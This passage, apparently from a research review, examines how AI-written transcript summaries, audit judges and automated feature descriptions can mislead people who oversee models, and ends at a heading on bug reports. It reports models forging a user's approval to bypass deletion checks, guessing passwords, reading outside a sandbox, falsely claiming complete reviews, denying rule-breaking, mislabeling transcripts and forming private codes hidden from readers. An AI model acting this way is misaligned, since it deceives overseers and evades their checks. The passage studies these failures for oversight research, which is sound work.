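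Such a study would have to be fairly large. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) suggests at least 20 participants per group, and perhaps 40, for measuring how well people learn to predict a robot's behavior. Just over 20 per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.88 standard deviations, the improvement Stringham and colleagues found. Two formats will probably differ by less than that. Detecting a difference half as large would take four times as many people, or about 400 across the five groups. Stringham and colleagues spent $390 on 20 participants, so at the same rate the experiment would cost about $7,800 per flaw.

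## Summaries of model transcripts written by language models

Unlike the people in those experiments, someone who oversees a modern language model usually can't look at every example. Each test produces a transcript of the whole conversation and any commands the model ran, and one audit can produce thousands. Overseers therefore often read a summary written by another language model. The summary's claims about when the tested model misbehaves are failure hypotheses, and they can be false in the same ways as a person's.

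### More transcripts than anyone can read

Anthropic publishes a system card with each Claude model it releases, describing how it tested the model and what it found. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, covers about 4,100 simulated conversations in one part of the assessment. At ten minutes per conversation, reading them all would take one person about 17 working weeks. Experts read hundreds of the tens of thousands of transcripts in the whole assessment.

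Reading a random sample would not solve the problem, because some worrying behaviors are rare. Someone who read 500 random transcripts would have about a 95% chance of missing a behavior that occurs in one transcript in 10,000. A program can search all the transcripts, but it may fail to detect the behavior.

### From transcripts to a summary

In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, an open-source auditing tool that the nonprofit Meridian Labs now develops. A researcher writes a short description of a situation to test. A language model called the auditor then plays the user, simulates any tools the tested model needs, and can rewind the conversation to try a different approach. Another model, the judge, reads the transcript. In the current version, *Inspect Petri*, the judge can score each transcript from 1 to 10 on 38 dimensions, such as unprompted flattery. It also justifies each score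 in writing, citing particular messages so the researcher can check the evidence.

The scores help researchers decide which transcripts to read, but can't replace reading them. When Anthropic tried Petri on 14 models, several attempted to report wrongdoing by the fictional organizations they worked for. Some did so even when the "wrongdoing" was harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. An overseer couldn't tell from a high whistleblowing score whether the model had reacted to a serious crime or a harmless act.

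Docent, a tool from the research organization Transluce, can analyze existing transcripts. In a typical analysis, according to Transluce, a language model first answers the same question about each transcript separately, such as whether the model in the transcript tried to open files that don't exist. A later step groups the answers by cause. The user can have the groups divided further until each is specific enough for a developer to act on.

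The resulting report cites the transcripts behind each claim, and a record of the steps lets the user trace a claim back to its source. But Transluce warns that each step can cite only what it received directly. If the grouping step received notes about the transcripts, its citations lead to those notes, and the user has to go back another step to find the original conversation. A correct link shows only that the conversation exists, so the overseer still has to check whether the conversation supports the claim.

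*Clio* (2024) describes an Anthropic system that summarizes millions of real users' conversations without requiring people to read them. A language model describes what each user asked for and leaves out personal details. The system groups similar descriptions, and a model summarizes each group. Another model then checks the summaries for private information. This protects users, but readers who see only a summary can't check it against quoted conversations.

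### A system card as a flaw report

Anthropic's September 2026 card combines summary claims, failure rates and quoted cases. Automated monitoring of the models' use inside the company found that Fable 5.1 worked around safety checks in fewer than one in 10,000 responses. According to the summary, the model sometimes did this by overstating what the user had authorized.

In one case, the model needed the user's explicit approval to delete something and made up a quotation from the user that began "Bypass limit for deletes please". A reader who saw only the word "overstating" in the summary might think the model had interpreted a vague instruction too generously, but the example shows that it invented the instruction. The example can't show how often this happens, though, and the rate includes only the cases that the program recognized.

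Other findings began with people reading transcripts. During training, Anthropic's staff noticed that some tasks rewarded the model for guessing passwords at login screens. They turned this observation into a hypothesis and tested it on tasks that had not shown the problem. Every Claude model they tested tried to guess the login details in every run.

An outside partner found that in one of thousands of trials, Fable 5.1 read files outside its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. The partner then searched further and found that an earlier model, Fable 5, had done the same thing in the same test. A summary of the earlier test would probably have left this out, because nobody had known to look for it. Keeping the original transcripts lets people search them again when they have a new hypothesis.

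Anthropic also gave a near-final draft of the card's alignment section to another of its models, Mythos 5, along with access to internal discussions. In its review, the model described the draft as accurate but objected to some omissions, including two observations that staff had grouped with the sandbox incident. Anthropic replied that it needed third parties' approval to describe these and considered them less concerning.

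### Matching a summary to a model

Yang and colleagues tested whether a summary is a better guide to a model than raw samples of its answers. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write summaries, called Report Cards, of how other language models performed on particular topics. For each card, Claude read 40 of a model's answers in batches of eight, noted strengths and weaknesses, and merged its notes as it went. In one card, it wrote that a model had a solid understanding of Newton's laws but made errors with action-reaction pairs and inclined planes.

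They then used the cards in a matching game. Another language model, the guesser, saw two models' answers to the same three questions and a card for each model. It had to match each card to a set of answers, so random guessing would be right half the time. The nine models made 72 pairs, counting each pair in both orders, and each pair had 120 sets of questions, which gave 8,640 samples per topic.

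For comparison, the guesser also played using four sample questions and answers from each model instead of a card. The last column of the table shows a simpler strategy, which always matches the model with the better overall score to the set with more correct answers.

| Topic | Raw samples | Summary | Knowing the stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school math | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| High school physics | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
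| High school chemistry | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| High school biology | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Corrigibility | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| Preference for immediate rewards | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Chinese grammar | 0.82 | 0.78 | Not available |

Summaries did better than raw samples in physics and chemistry, but much worse on corrigibility and the preference for immediate rewards. The corrigibility questions tested whether a model would accept changes that made it less helpful, honest or harmless.

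### When writing style gives the answer away

The samples may have outperformed the cards on those topics partly because models have recognizable writing habits. If one model often begins with "As an AI language model," the guesser can match its samples to its new answers by that phrase alone, without learning anything about which changes the model would accept. Yang and colleagues designed the cards to leave out such habits.

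To test this explanation, the researchers removed the style from the answers that the guesser had to match. For school subjects, they had GPT-4 Turbo paraphrase the answers. For the corrigibility questions, paraphrasing left too many clues, so they deleted the reasoning and kept only the final choice. Accuracy then fell more sharply with raw samples than with summaries, and the summaries gave the highest accuracy. Much of the samples' earlier advantage had apparently come from style.

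But deleting the reasoning removed information an overseer might care about. In one case, researchers asked a model to stop helping people who said they supported veganism. The model wrote that it was hesitant, then agreed. The shortened answer was just "(A)," the same as if it had agreed enthusiastically.

Sometimes a model's style is the flaw. If a model flatters its users, a summarizer told to ignore style could leave that out, while a few raw transcripts would show it immediately.

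### How much the summary added

In physics, the summary scored 0.73, only slightly better than the 0.70 from knowing which model was stronger. Across the seven school and college subjects in the full test, summaries averaged 0.69, knowing the stronger model averaged 0.67, and samples averaged 0.63. For these subjects, at least in this game, details like the cards' notes on inclined planes and electric fields added little to a single score. The gap was much larger on corrigibility, where the summary scored 0.74 and knowing the stronger model scored 0.56.

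The summaries also drew on more evidence than the samples provided. Each card was based on 40 answers, but the guesser could process only enough text to read four samples at once, or two in world history. Many current models could read all 40. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a summary is better than the examples used to write it, only that it can be a more compact guide. In a separate comparison, accuracy was 69% with cards averaging 899 words and 61% with samples averaging 1,694 words.

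The results also depended heavily on the reader. In another test with summaries, Llama 3 8B guessed slightly worse than chance, scoring between 0.43 and 0.49 on four subjects, while the much larger Llama 3.1 405B scored between 0.70 and 0.84. Human readers might do better or worse than either model.

Eighteen volunteers rated excerpts from the cards, giving them average scores above 4 out of 5 for relevance, informativeness and clarity. But they saw the model's answer next to each excerpt and, unlike participants in the human prediction studies, did not have to predict anything. A language model given the same instructions often rated the excerpts differently. The rank correlation between its ratings and the volunteers' was 0.31 for informativeness and 0.04 for clarity, where 1 would mean the same ranking and 0 no relationship.

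Yang and colleagues tested faithfulness separately. They had a language model compare pairs of cards and choose the stronger model, then converted these choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. They also computed Elo ratings from the models' actual answers. Ratings based on cards matched these better than ratings based on a few samples did. This is good evidence that the cards conveyed overall ability, but a card could pass this test while being wrong about a particular weakness.

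### How summaries go wrong

A summary can be too general to be useful. When Yang and colleagues had a language model summarize all the answers at once, the cards tended to miss details that distinguished one model from another. Summarizing the answers in batches helped, and in physics, accuracy in the matching game rose from 0.64 after the first batch to 0.69 after the fifth. Still, one finished card described Claude 3.5 Sonnet's "unwavering commitment to its ethical principles," which could apply to several models and doesn't indicate when this one might fail.

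A precise-looking number can also be vague. In the system card for the later Mythos 5.2, 43% of audit transcripts have a high score for awareness of being tested. The blogger cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the wording is confusing and that the card has little information about how this awareness changed the model's behavior. If the model was more careful because it recognized a test, the audit would make it look safer than it is. A few pairs of transcripts, with and without signs of a test, would help a reader judge whether this happened.

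Rare cases can disappear when a program groups transcripts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), which examines how attackers could extract private information from Clio's summaries, notes that Clio removes small groups, for example those with fewer than 50 conversations. This protects people whose unusual requests might identify them. But if a model encouraged self-harm in 40 out of a million conversations, and Clio grouped those together, the summary would omit them. A user who asks Docent for the most common failures could also miss rare ones, even without a privacy rule.

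The program can also report a pattern that isn't a flaw. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested language models as customer service agents for a bank, and had two other language models check the transcripts for misleading messages. The checking models often flagged the statement that a transfer was "under standard processing." But the bank's manual required the agents to say this after certain security checks, so the researchers excluded these cases. An overseer who didn't know about this rule could have been misled by a coherent, well-cited summary that described the statement as a flaw.

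A summary of failed transcripts can wrongly give a common behavior as the cause of the failures. People looking at photographs a model got wrong can make the same error. Transluce suggests comparing failed and successful attempts at the same task to see whether avoiding the supposed mistake made a difference.

The summarizer may also share weaknesses with the model under test. Anthropic's card uses Claude models to judge other Claude models in several places, and it reports that Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them. The judges used in the card may not have had the same bias, but the finding is a reason to use judges from different companies. Even those judges can miss the same things if they were trained on similar text.

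Deliberate mislabeling is a more serious possibility. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues found that models in simulated high-stakes situations sometimes mislabeled transcripts to influence what happened later. The experiments were designed to bring out misbehavior, so they don't show how often models would do this in an ordinary audit.

### Measured errors

No one seems to have published a general error rate for reports from Petri or Docent, but studies of similar tasks give some idea of the risks. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found that AI agents reviewing sets of files left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9% of runs. In 59% to 96% of those incomplete runs, depending on the model, the agent's report either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. An agent summarizing a folder of transcripts could do the same. A tool that sends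 each transcript to a model separately can at least record that the model received it.

An agent's account of its own actions can be wrong too. In the banking study, the agent broke the bank's rules in 287 episodes. In 26.1% of these, both judges agreed that the agent had denied doing what it had just done. Typically, it processed a withdrawal after the deadline, then told the customer that the deadline had passed. A summarizer that read only the messages would conclude that the agent had obeyed the rule, so summarizers also need the record of the agent's actions.

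The less cautious judge put the share at 41.3%. An overseer who used only that judge would report a much higher rate than one who required both judges to agree. When judges disagree, someone should read the transcripts before reporting a rate.

Overseers can measure how often a program errs on their own question. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout*, a tool that searches transcripts for particular behaviors, lets users compare its results with labels that people have assigned. The share of flags that are correct depends on how common the flaw is in the transcripts checked. Suppose 10 of 10,000 transcripts show a flaw, and a program finds nine of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will flag about 109 transcripts, of which only 8% show the flaw. In a check on 100 transcripts with the flaw and 100 without it, about 99% of the same program's flags would be correct.

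A stricter program produces fewer false alarms but misses more real cases. Anthropic set one program to flag only clear cases in which a model's final report contradicted what the model had done. The program flagged 0.18% of Mythos 5.1's attempts on a set of training tasks shared with older models. The true share is probably higher, because the program ignored doubtful cases.

Missed cases are harder to count, since someone would have to find them among thousands of transcripts that the program didn't flag. Researchers can instead use transcripts with known problems and investigate each miss. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) does this for AI monitors by checking whether the monitor opened the right file, whether it received the relevant evidence, and how it assessed that evidence. If the evidence never reached the monitor, researchers have to change what the monitor reads, because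 improving its assessments wouldn't help it catch the problem.

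## Written descriptions of a model's internal features

An overseer can also look for flaws inside a model, where a problem may exist before it shows up in any transcript. When a neural network processes an input, each unit produces a number called its activation. Researchers look for features, which are units or combinations of units whose activity seems to stand for some property of the input, such as the presence of a stop sign.

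A researcher can report what a feature responds to by showing the inputs that activate it most strongly or by writing a description such as "activates on stop signs." The description is much like a failure hypothesis, except that it predicts when the feature will be active instead of when the model will fail. It can be false in the same ways, and even if it is right about what activates the feature, it can mislead readers about how the feature affects the model's answers.

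### Describe, predict, score

Large models have too many features for people to describe by hand. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) automated the description of neurons, or single units, in GPT-2, an early language model.

Their program runs a large collection of text through GPT-2 and records how strongly each word or piece of a word activates the neuron. It shows the passages with the strongest activations to GPT-4, which writes a short description. GPT-4 then gets only this description and predicts the neuron's activations on test passages. The program scores the description by the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relationship.

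Because of the prediction step, a description can't score well just by sounding plausible. But the score depends heavily on the test passages. Bills and colleagues used five passages that contained the neuron's strongest activations and five random ones.

Suppose a feature in the stop-sign detector responds to bright red. The five photographs that activate it most all happen to show new stop signs, so a language model wrongly describes it as responding to "stop signs." To score this description, a program predicts an activation of 10 for any photograph with a stop sign and 0 for any other.

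| Photographs | Prediction | Actual activations |
|---|---|---|
| The five that activate the feature most, all new stop signs | 10 | 10, 9, 9, 8, 8 |
| Five random street scenes without stop signs | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Five other stop signs, two clean and three faded | 10 | 7, 5, 0, 0, 0 |
| A red bus, a red van, a hedge, an empty road and a gray house | 0 | 7, 5, 0, 0, 0 |

On the first ten photographs, the correlation is 0.99. On the last ten, the average activation is 2.4 both with and without a stop sign, so the correlation is zero. A researcher who tested only the first ten would report a nearly perfect score for a description that fails on ordinary photographs.

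### The interpretability illusion

Researchers already had reason to distrust top examples. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, another early language model. Among questions from Quora, the sentences that activated it most were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they began with a date and described an event. In novels, several described a character taking something out of a pocket or briefcase. Anyone who looked at only one of these collections could have written a confident description that did not fit the other two.

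Across four collections, the researchers found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron. They also tested random directions, which are arbitrary combinations of units that nobody expects to mean anything. Two annotators both saw a pattern in the top ten sentences for 80% of the 25 neurons and 82% of the 33 random directions, compared with 14% of randomly chosen sets of sentences. The samples were small, but the result suggests that a shared theme is weak evidence of what a feature stands for. BERT represents similar sentences in similar ways, so the top sentences in almost any direction will resemble one another.

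### Stricter tests of the best descriptions

Bills and colleagues' program described all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. According to OpenAI's own summary, over 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly, and GPT-4 wrote worse descriptions than people did. Scores improved when GPT-4 proposed counterexamples and revised its description after seeing the neuron's activations on them.

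Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of the descriptions that had scored at least 0.8. For each one, a language model listed words and phrases that fitted the description, and the researchers checked whether they activated the neuron. They also searched a large body of text for words that activated the neuron and checked whether those words fitted the description. This gave two measures:

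precision = inputs that fit the description and activate the feature ÷ inputs that fit the description

recall = inputs that fit the description and activate the feature ÷ inputs that activate the feature

In the invented example, two of the five stop signs in the third row activate the feature, so precision on the last ten photographs is 0.4. Four of those ten activate it, and two of the four show stop signs, so recall is 0.5. The 300 descriptions from GPT-4, supposedly among the best, averaged 0.64 for precision and 0.50 for recall. One neuron described as responding to "days of the week" was active for Wednesday but not for Thursday, and also in a sentence about Philadelphia.

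The original score could easily miss such errors. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that responds only to "2000" but is described as "year 2000 and 2001." If one passage in 1,000 mentions 2001, the chance that at least one of the five random test passages does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%, so the test would almost always miss the false half of the description.

Some descriptions were also too vague to test precisely. More than 30% of those in Bills and colleagues' collection contain the phrase "related to." One, "mentions of pizza and related food items," could mean all Italian food, the ingredients of pizza, or both. A few examples from just inside and just outside the intended category would show which foods it includes.

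### Which scores can detect a bad description

Researchers have scored feature descriptions in many ways, often without explaining their choice. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, checked 18 of these scores. They begin with a feature that responds only to pets and a test set of six photographs showing two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Four possible descriptions get these scores:

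| Description | Recall | Precision | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The description "animal" is too broad but has perfect recall, while "dog" and "cat" are too narrow but have perfect precision. Only "pet" has a perfect Jaccard index, which here measures the overlap between the photographs that fit the description and those that activate the feature.

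The researchers turned this idea into two tests, both of which start with correct labels showing which inputs fit the right description. The missing-labels test removes about half of the labels at random, as if the description were too narrow. The extra-labels test adds about as many wrong labels as there were right ones, as if the description were too broad. A sound score should fall in both tests. To pass, a score had to drop by more than 0.001 for over 90% of features, both in real vision and language models and in simulations.

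Only five scores passed: correlation, cosine similarity, the Jaccard index, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) and the area under the precision-recall curve. Correlation fell for more than 99% of the real features in each test. But when half of the test inputs were those that most activated the feature, as in Bills and colleagues' method, correlation fell for only 60% of features in the extra-labels test. The weaker result came from the choice of inputs and not from a flaw in correlation itself.

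Recall never fell in the extra-labels test. This is a serious problem for a common human evaluation in which people judge whether a description fits a feature's top inputs. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng show that this evaluation measures only recall, so people could approve "animal" for the pet feature.

Accuracy, the share of all inputs on which the description gives the right prediction, also failed. Most features are active on few inputs. If a feature is active on 10 of 10,000 inputs, a description that covers those 10 and 10 others is 99.9% accurate, even though half of the inputs it covers don't activate the feature.

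A score can pass both tests and still be poor, so the researchers also tried the scores on features with known functions, such as the final units that produce a classifier's labels. They measured how well each score ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones, where 1 is perfect. Correlation did best at 0.88, followed by recall at 0.67 and, at 0.66, correlation with half of the inputs chosen from those that activate the feature most.

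### Asking people about ordinary inputs

Correlation is expensive to measure if people have to judge which inputs fit a description. The sample also has to be large, because a random set of 90 photographs might contain none that fits a rare description such as "lizard." Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* that labeling a whole test set costs about $600 per description.

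To reduce the number of labels needed, the researchers chose mainly photographs that would affect the correlation most, such as those on which the feature was very active and the description probably fitted. They estimated the fit with SigLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. They then gave these photographs less weight to correct for picking them more often. This achieved the same accuracy with about one-thirtieth of the labels.

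They also had to deal with mistakes by the paid raters, who were wrong about 13% of the time. Suppose that 1% of photographs show a lizard, and two raters independently report one in the same photograph. By Bayes' rule, the chance that they are right is:

0.01 × 0.87² ÷ (0.01 × 0.87² + 0.99 × 0.13²) = 31%

Two raters can therefore agree and still be more likely wrong than right. The researchers combined the ratings with SigLIP's estimate for each photograph, which cut the number of ratings they needed by another factor of about five.

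The full study compared five methods of writing descriptions for 100 neurons in each of two image classifiers. Two raters judged 90 photographs for each of the 1,000 descriptions. The study cost $720, compared with an estimated $108,000 without its cost-saving measures.

The best method, Linear Explanations, had an average correlation of 0.19, followed by CLIP-Dissect at 0.16. The other three averaged about 0.12, including two that used large language models to write detailed descriptions. Rating errors may have lowered all these figures, but even the best method's descriptions predicted a neuron's activity on the whole collection poorly. The researchers suspect that the language models wrote descriptions that were too specific because they focused on the top inputs. Linear Explanations was the only one of the five methods designed to fit the full range of activations.

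The comparison may favor Linear Explanations because it learned its descriptions with help from SigLIP, a model that also helped select the photographs and interpret the ratings. When the researchers interpreted the ratings without SigLIP, Linear Explanations still came first, but by a smaller margin.

### What a feature does to the output

A developer who wants to repair a model needs to know what strengthening or weakening a feature will do. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature that is active mainly on sentences about business and financial competition. When the researchers amplified it, the model wrote more about war. Together, these facts suggest that the feature promotes the word "war," as in "trade war" and "bidding war." Someone who knew only what activated the feature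 might amplify it expecting more writing about finance.

The researchers tested descriptions against both the inputs that activate a feature and the feature's effect on the model's output. For the input test, a language model read a description and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The description passed if the first five had a higher average activation, by any margin. For the output test, the researchers amplified the feature while the model continued prompts such as "I think," then did the same with two random features. A judge model read the description and tried to pick the matching set of texts from the three, so random guessing would be right a third of the time.

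Researchers compared descriptions based on a feature's top inputs with two kinds based on its effect on output. One kind used the words that the feature's internal weights score highest, and the other used the words whose scores changed most when the researchers amplified the feature. On one set of features in Google's Gemma 2 model, descriptions based on top inputs passed the output test 49.2% of the time, compared with 56.5% and 54.9% for the other two kinds. Descriptions based on top inputs did best on the input test. For neurons in a version of Llama 3.1, for example, they passed 85.6% of the time, compared with 71.2% and 74%. Combining the sources generally worked best on both tests.

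For 100 features, the researchers also compared two descriptions that had each passed both tests, one based on the top inputs and the other on the favored words. In 41 pairs, the descriptions were similar. In 23, they covered different parts of what the feature did, and in another 23, the favored words suggested a broader concept. The remaining 13 pairs had no clear connection. Even descriptions that pass both tests can therefore be incomplete.

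A feature's effect on the model's output can also help find inputs that activate it. Researchers call a feature "dead" if no text in their collection activates it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote new prompts based on the words that dead features promoted or suppressed. These prompts activated 62% of the dead features they tried in the model's main stream of activations, but only 9% of those in another part of each layer. If a collection has no examples of a behavior, it may just lack the inputs that would cause it.

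Huang and colleagues tested how neurons affect a model's output by copying their activations from one prompt to another. For example, if a group of neurons carried information about places, copying their activations from a prompt about another country should make the model name that country's capital. On most tasks, neurons that the researchers chose by their GPT-4 descriptions had about as much effect as randomly chosen ones. A developer who used those descriptions to decide which neurons to edit would have done little better than by guessing.

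### Showing pictures instead

Examples can help people predict a feature's activity without any description. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed ten participants some images that activated a feature very strongly and others that activated it very weakly, then asked them which of two new photographs would activate it strongly.

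Some of the example images were ordinary photographs, and others were synthetic images that a program had optimized to activate the feature. People chose correctly 92% of the time with photographs and 82% with synthetic images, compared with 50% for guessing. With photographs, they were also more confident and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster. This fits the trouble people had recognizing planted flaws from synthetic images.

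In a second experiment with 23 people, those who saw only one strongly activating image per feature were right 73% of the time with photographs and 65% with synthetic images. Including several examples in a report instead of one will probably help the reader considerably. Experience with neural networks made no significant difference.

But the researchers chose the new photographs with the highest and lowest activations to give people the best chance of success. Someone shown the five new stop signs from the invented example would easily choose another new stop sign over a hedge, but might choose wrongly between a faded sign and a red bus. The 92% therefore doesn't measure how well people would do on ordinary inputs. The study also can't show whether photographs are better than words, because nobody in it received a written description.

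### Features that respond to several things

Many features respond to things that seem unrelated, which researchers call polysemanticity. Suppose a feature has an activation of 10 for stop signs and 7 for ripe tomatoes. If a collection has plenty of stop signs, the nine photographs with the highest activations will include no tomatoes. A language model that sees only those photographs will write "stop signs," so the written description will omit the tomatoes too. Borowski and colleagues mention this concern about images that show only a feature's extremes. The remedy is to sample inputs from the whole range of activations.

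If tomatoes are as common as stop signs and activate the feature just as strongly, the nine top photographs will almost always include both, since the chance that all nine show the same thing is 2 × 0.5⁹, or 0.4%. A reader can then see that there are two kinds of input, but might look for something the two share and settle on "red objects," which would wrongly include fire engines.

Keeping a description short can mean choosing between one that is too narrow and one that is too broad. For a feature that activates on stop signs and ripe tomatoes, "stop signs" has perfect precision but misses half of the inputs that activate the feature, while "red objects" includes them all along with many that don't. "Stop signs or ripe tomatoes" is correct but longer. When Oikarinen and colleagues let one version of Linear Explanations use several concepts per neuron, its average correlation in an automated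 test on one classifier rose from 0.18 to 0.29. However, its descriptions contained more than four concepts on average, so they took more effort to read and check.

Some features may also be impossible to describe in words. OpenAI notes that a neuron could represent a concept that people don't understand or have no word for. Examples would at least let a reader see that the inputs that activate the neuron belong together.

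One way to reduce the problem is to train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to express a layer's activity in terms of many features that are each rarely active. Ideally, each feature has a single meaning. EleutherAI, a research group, estimated that a language model could describe 1.5 million such features of GPT-2 for $1,300, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods. At the lower price, testing the descriptions properly with human raters would cost far more than writing them.

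### Models that put activations into words

Newer methods train a language model to read activations directly, without collecting top inputs. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes models that receive another model's activations and a question about them. Their training includes predicting the text before or after the point the activations came from, and answering questions about the other model's standing instructions.

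*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) repeats a warning from the method's developers that these models, called oracles, often answer even when their confidence is low. Oracles may also omit information that the activations contain, a problem that *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines. An overseer therefore can't treat an oracle's failure to report a problem as evidence that nothing is wrong.

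Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two models together. One, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a few paragraphs of text. The other, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activation from the text alone. The closer it gets, the greater the verbalizer's reward. The researchers measure success as:

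variance explained = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction ÷ average squared distance of activations from their mean)

A reconstructor that always produced the average activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Theirs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Anthropic used the method to investigate why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or other languages. In one case, the verbalizer's text suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to search the training data, where they found the evidence in examples that paired English translations of foreign-language prompts with untranslated responses.

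They also tested whether a description was related to the model's output. Claude was about to finish a rhyme with "rabbit," and the verbalizer's text mentioned rabbits. The researchers changed the text to mention a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to Claude's own activations. The rhyme changed as they intended about half the time.

### Whether the new descriptions are true

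Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that their verbalizers invent details. For a passage about a historical dynasty, the description might name a king the passage never mentions. The general theme is usually right, and a claim is more likely to be true if it appears in the descriptions of several neighboring words.

Good reconstruction doesn't rule out such errors. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that good reconstruction shows only that a text contains enough information to identify an activation, much as a library's shelf number identifies a book without describing its contents. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an early experiment in which the descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. The experimenter took this mostly as confirmation that the two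 models worked together, not that the descriptions were good.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested a released verbalizer with a reconstruction score of 0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Dingeto changed 1,517 specific claims in its descriptions, one at a time, and measured whether the reconstruction got worse. Only about 2% of the changes made it noticeably worse. The test isn't very sensitive, so the true share is probably higher, but the score clearly depended more on the gist of the descriptions than on the details. An overseer who saw 0.84 beside a description could easily take it as support for every sentence.

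In smaller experiments with artificial text, Dingeto also found that the two models developed private codes. The verbalizer used false wording that the reconstructor had learned to interpret, so the reconstruction was good but the wording would have misled a human reader. When Dingeto substituted a reconstructor that hadn't trained with that verbalizer, the false wording no longer improved the reconstruction much, while true claims still did. Swapping the reconstructor is therefore a useful check for private codes.

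*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) uses tests with known answers. In one, a small language model, Qwen3-8B, had to work out a writer's age group or native language, or the period of a book. It usually did better with descriptions of its own activations than with the original text. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better than Qwen from the text alone. A description's value may therefore depend on how much the reader could have learned from the raw material.

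The researchers also tried rewarding the verbalizer for true claims and penalizing false ones. Doing this briefly at the end of training made its checkable claims more accurate, but when they did it throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged, presumably because a vague claim is harder to mark as false. People who write flaw reports may also write vaguely if reviewers penalize errors but don't reward detail.

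Longer training did not always help either. The reconstructions kept improving, but the descriptions got better at first and then worse at revealing a book's period and the methods Qwen used to solve math problems. A developer who tracked only the reconstruction score would have missed this decline.

Bazzani and Mossing also report an earlier finding that several tools that read activations, including these autoencoders, did no better than a method using only the transcript at predicting whether a change to a prompt would change a model's behavior. An overseer who suspects that a phrase caused a failure should therefore still remove the phrase and run the model again.

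## What bug bounties and disclosure forms ask for

Most people who find a flaw in an AI system can't look inside it, so they have to describe what they saw to the company that runs it. They do this on a disclosure form or through a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for useful reports. Triage staff read these reports first. They try to reproduce the failure, judge how serious it is, check whether someone has already reported it, and pass it to a team that can fix it.

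Raw examples help most with reproducing a flaw, because staff can run the same input. A failure hypothesis helps more with finding duplicates and deciding which team should handle the report. Two transcripts in which a chatbot reveals a customer's address may share almost no wording, but staff can easily match the reports if both say that the chatbot leaks addresses to people posing as couriers. To judge severity, staff need an example that shows the harm and a claim about how often it happens.

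### What programmers want from a bug report

For *What Makes a Good Bug Report?* (2008), Bettenburg, Just and colleagues surveyed experienced developers and bug reporters from three open-source projects, Apache, Eclipse and Mozilla. After removing inconsistent answers, they kept responses from 130 developers and 215 reporters. Developers marked which of 16 kinds of information they had used to fix bugs, then chose up to three that had helped most. Reporters marked which kinds they had provided, then chose up to three that were hardest to provide.

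| Information | Of the developers who had used it, share who ranked it among the most helpful | Of the reporters who had provided it, share who ranked it among the hardest to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Steps to reproduce the bug | 83% | 51% |
| Stack trace (the functions running when the program crashed) | 57% | 24% |
| Test case (code that triggers the bug) | 51% | 75% |
| Observed behavior | 33% | 2% |
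| Summary | 13% | 4% |
| Severity | 0% | 5% |

Developers clearly preferred evidence to the reporter's opinion of it. But the survey asked about fixing bugs, and a summary is usually most useful before a developer starts fixing one. Bettenburg and colleagues warn that people may still need the items that developers ranked low to understand or sort a report.

Reporters mostly knew what developers wanted. The rank correlation between what developers found helpful and what reporters expected them to find helpful was 0.84. But what reporters provided had essentially no relationship to what developers found helpful, with a correlation of −0.04. Reporters seem to have left out test cases because they are hard to write, so software that records the failure automatically would probably help more than a reminder on the form.

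The Eclipse bug report that developers rated highest contained both a hypothesis and an example. Its title claimed that a "selection listener," code that reacts when the user selects an item, stopped a list from expanding. The reporter supplied a short program and two steps. Double-clicking an item would fail to expand it, but doing the same with the listener disabled would work. Developers could use the program to reproduce the bug and check the title's claim by comparing the two results. Only three developers rated this report, but all gave it full marks.

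### Failures that come and go

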